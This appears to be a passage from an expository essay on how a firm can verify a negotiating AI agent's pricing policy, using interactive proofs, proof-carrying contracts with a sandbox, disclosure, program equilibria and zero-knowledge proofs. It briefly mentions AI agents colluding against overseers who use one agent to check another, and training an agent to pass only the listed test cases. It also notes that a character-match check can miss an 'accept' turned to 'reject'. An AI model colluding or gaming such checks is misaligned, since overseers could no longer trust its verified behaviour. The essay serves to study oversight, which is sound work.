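A rival seller could make the firm's work much easier. To refute a claim that the agent never accepts a low offer, the rival only has to name one situation on the list in which the agent does, and the firm can confirm this with a single run. If the rival names none, that supports the claim only if the rival has searched the list and would gain by reporting a violation. The protocols of Canetti and colleagues likewise depend on at least one honest prover.

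The result covers only the listed situations. The agent may still accept a price that falls between two listed prices, or give in to an argument that appears in none of the 100 exchanges. A company that knows the list in advance can also train the agent to reject low offers in just those situations. It is safer to draw the list at random from the generator after the company has committed to the policy. If the agent then passes in all million situations, the firm also learns that the violation rate under the generator is at most about three in a million.

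### Every situation

The strongest claim holds without exception, but it can be proved only for simple policies. Sum-check can prove it if a situation consists of about 40 yes-or-no facts. Formal verifiers can handle prices and dates as continuous quantities if the network is small enough. Neither method is feasible for a large model that reads free text. Having the weights does not remove the difficulty, as Canetti and colleagues showed for two competing provers who have the models' full descriptions.

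The company can avoid the problem by giving the agent a short program that calculates the company's share of the surplus from each offer and blocks acceptance if the share is below 40%. The firm then only has to read this program and confirm that the agent cannot accept an offer without going through it. It doesn't need to know anything about the network, which can be any size.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this idea into a general system. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock. Before the agent can do anything that affects the outside world, such as making a payment, it must supply a proof that the action complies with the agreement. The Airlock works out which statement needs proving, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

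In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and the contract requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. When the agent requests a rating, the answer is 5, and asking again gives the same answer. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold whatever the agent does. The parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does.

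*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes short cryptographic proofs that an action satisfies an agreed policy, so that the other side doesn't have to repeat the computation.

The negotiating agent's contract would state that the agent accepts no offer below the 40% line. This would make the threat credible without certifying the policy. But the method only prevents forbidden actions. It does not show that the agent will accept a good offer, and it does not stop a manager at the company from accepting $66 by telephone.

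### What disclosure adds

A firm with a copy of the policy doesn't need a certificate if it knows everything the agent will see, because it can run the copy on the offers it is considering. Trying every whole-dollar price from $60 to $75 takes 16 runs and reveals the lowest price the agent would accept now. The firm can also play out whole negotiations against the copy, and would probably discover that the agent gives way after three refusals.

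An opponent with a copy of the policy can try thousands of arguments in private and use the one that works, and the company will see only the final attempt. Disclosure therefore makes the policy's exceptions easier to exploit, unless they depend on something only the company knows, such as a secret reference number.

If the agent also receives private information, such as the company's costs or instructions from its manager, the firm cannot run the copy on the actual situation. The firm then has to consider every value this information could have, so a certificate that covers many situations becomes useful.

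*Open-source game theory* studies agents that can read each other's programs. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can do better by submitting a different program. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), these programs can be software, model weights or even a company's bylaws.

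The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other will cooperate. Neither player gains by switching to another program, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

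DupocBot's proof concerns only a single encounter with its opponent. The firm that runs its copy on 16 prices likewise asks only about the negotiation at hand. The agents in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) also look for proofs about each other's source code, which doesn't have to be in the same programming language. DupocBot and these agents find the proofs themselves, whereas in an interactive proof the verifier gets help from a prover it does not trust.

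Duclaux and colleagues also study *partial transparency*, where a program knows only roughly what its opponent is. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, players cooperated more when they knew more about each other. This worries them, because cooperating AI agents can collude against the people who use one agent to check another. A certificate about a rate provides only partial transparency, because after 3,000 successful tests the firm still cannot distinguish an agent that rejects every low offer from one that accepts one in a million.

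Being able to check a claim can be a disadvantage. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues about agents that can give up some payoff to simulate one another. Simulation can produce cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make agents worse off by enabling new threats. The 40% rule is such a threat, because a firm that cannot check it might try offering $66, while a firm that has confirmed it must pay at least $76 or give up the part. The firm may therefore refuse to run the protocol, or claim that the check failed. If the test cases are public, outsiders can repeat the check to see whether it really failed.

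Disclosure can also reveal more than the company intends. A buyer who knows what a seller believes about demand can sometimes work out the seller's costs from its price. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how a seller can commit to secret rules for a sale, prove that the rules have a stated property, and later prove that the outcome followed from them. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs and needs no trusted intermediary. To illustrate the risk of relying on one, they cite Goethe, who gave his lawyer the secret minimum price for one of his works, which the lawyer leaked to the publisher.

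With a method like this, the company could prove that the agent follows the 40% rule without revealing the agent's weights. But the company would first need a proof that the rule holds in every situation, which is feasible only for the simple policies described above. Hammond and Adam-Day want AI systems to be able to question one another without passing on private information or dangerous abilities. They define a training game for a prover and a verifier in which certain equilibria are zero-knowledge proofs.

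### When the firm would want the best policy in a class

With PAC verification, the firm could check that no policy in a given class does much better than the disclosed one, but not whether the agent rejects low offers. A policy can be nearly the best in its class and still accept low offers, and always rejecting them can be a poor policy because it loses too many sales.

A counterparty would want this kind of proof if the two sides were choosing a rule together. Suppose the company and the firm expect to trade thousands of parts and want a formula for deciding which trades to make. The company proposes one, and the firm suspects the company has passed over a formula that would make fewer mistakes. The class is all formulas of the agreed form, and the loss is the share of past orders on which a formula gives the wrong decision. If each of 100 products has its own cut-off and ε is 0.1, learning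 the best formula takes on the order of 10,000 labelled orders, while verifying the company's proposal takes on the order of 1,000. If the company trades with many firms, it could publish one of Ngo and Kim's certificates, and each firm could check it against its own orders.

PAC verification could also help a firm that wants to hire the agent to negotiate for it, since the firm cares how well the agent performs compared with rival agents. But the data are harder to obtain, because a record shows how an opponent responded to the offer made, not how they would have responded to a different one. The firm would need a simulator to supply the missing responses, and the proof would then apply only to the simulated opponents.

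If the firm only wants a simple rule that predicts the disclosed agent's decisions, PAC verification's savings in labelled examples matter little, because the firm can produce as many as it likes by running its copy. The company can still save the firm the work of searching for the best rule.

### Conditions that no protocol checks

All of these certificates assume that the agent in the negotiation uses the disclosed policy. The firm can test this by running its copy on the same messages and comparing the replies. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a check of this kind that accepts if the share of matching characters is above a threshold. Small but important differences can pass such a check. In a message of 200 characters, replacing "accept" with "reject" changes four characters, so 98% of the characters still match.

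The company could instead prove that a model it has committed to produced each reply. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports that one earlier system needs about 120 seconds to prove a single pass through a 7-billion-parameter model.

Special hardware offers another solution. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes systems in which a protected processor measures an agent's base model, later adjustments to its weights, and its tools. The agent includes the resulting identifier in its messages, and the firm can compare it with the disclosed policy's identifier. The firm has to trust the hardware, and the identifier shows which software is running but not how it behaves.

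The company must also leave the policy unchanged after the check, so an agent that keeps learning from its negotiations needs a new certificate after every update. If the agent only stores notes and consults them later, its policy stays the same, but the notes become part of the situation, so the generator or the list has to include them.

A program or an agreed judge must also be able to tell whether the agent has broken the rule. The 40% line depends on what the part is worth to the buying firm, which only that firm knows. If the firm says the part is worth $80, the surplus appears to be $20 and the line drops to $68. The agent can accept $68 without breaking the rule, even though its own company gets only 20% of the real surplus. Zero-knowledge proofs about the data that agents exchange cannot solve this by themselves. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), the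 proofs start from values that a party committed to, and a party can commit to a false value.

Free text causes similar problems. The agent might accept $76 and promise a $10 discount on the next order, or write that it "could probably live with" $70. The parties must decide in advance whether these count as violations. Ciliberto and colleagues let them appoint an expert to decide, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict both sides treat as correct. If the two sides use different judges, disagreements between the judges limit how small a difference in rates an audit can detect. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, makes the agent's duties checkable without an AI judge. It also shows that reaching an agreement isn't evidence that the agent represented its user faithfully.

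Finally, the situation includes the whole negotiation so far. If each side has made five offers at any of 100 prices, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, and a list of a million situations covers a negligible fraction of them. Small rates also add up over a negotiation, so an agent that accepts one low offer in a thousand may do so in up to 2% of negotiations that contain 20 low offers.

The company can make the claim much easier to check by limiting the agent's inputs. Suppose the part of the agent that accepts or rejects offers receives only the cost, the reported value, the latest offer and the number of rounds left. With 100 possible values for each of the first three and 20 for the last, there are 20 million possible inputs. The company can run a small network on all of them, and nothing else an opponent writes can affect the decision.
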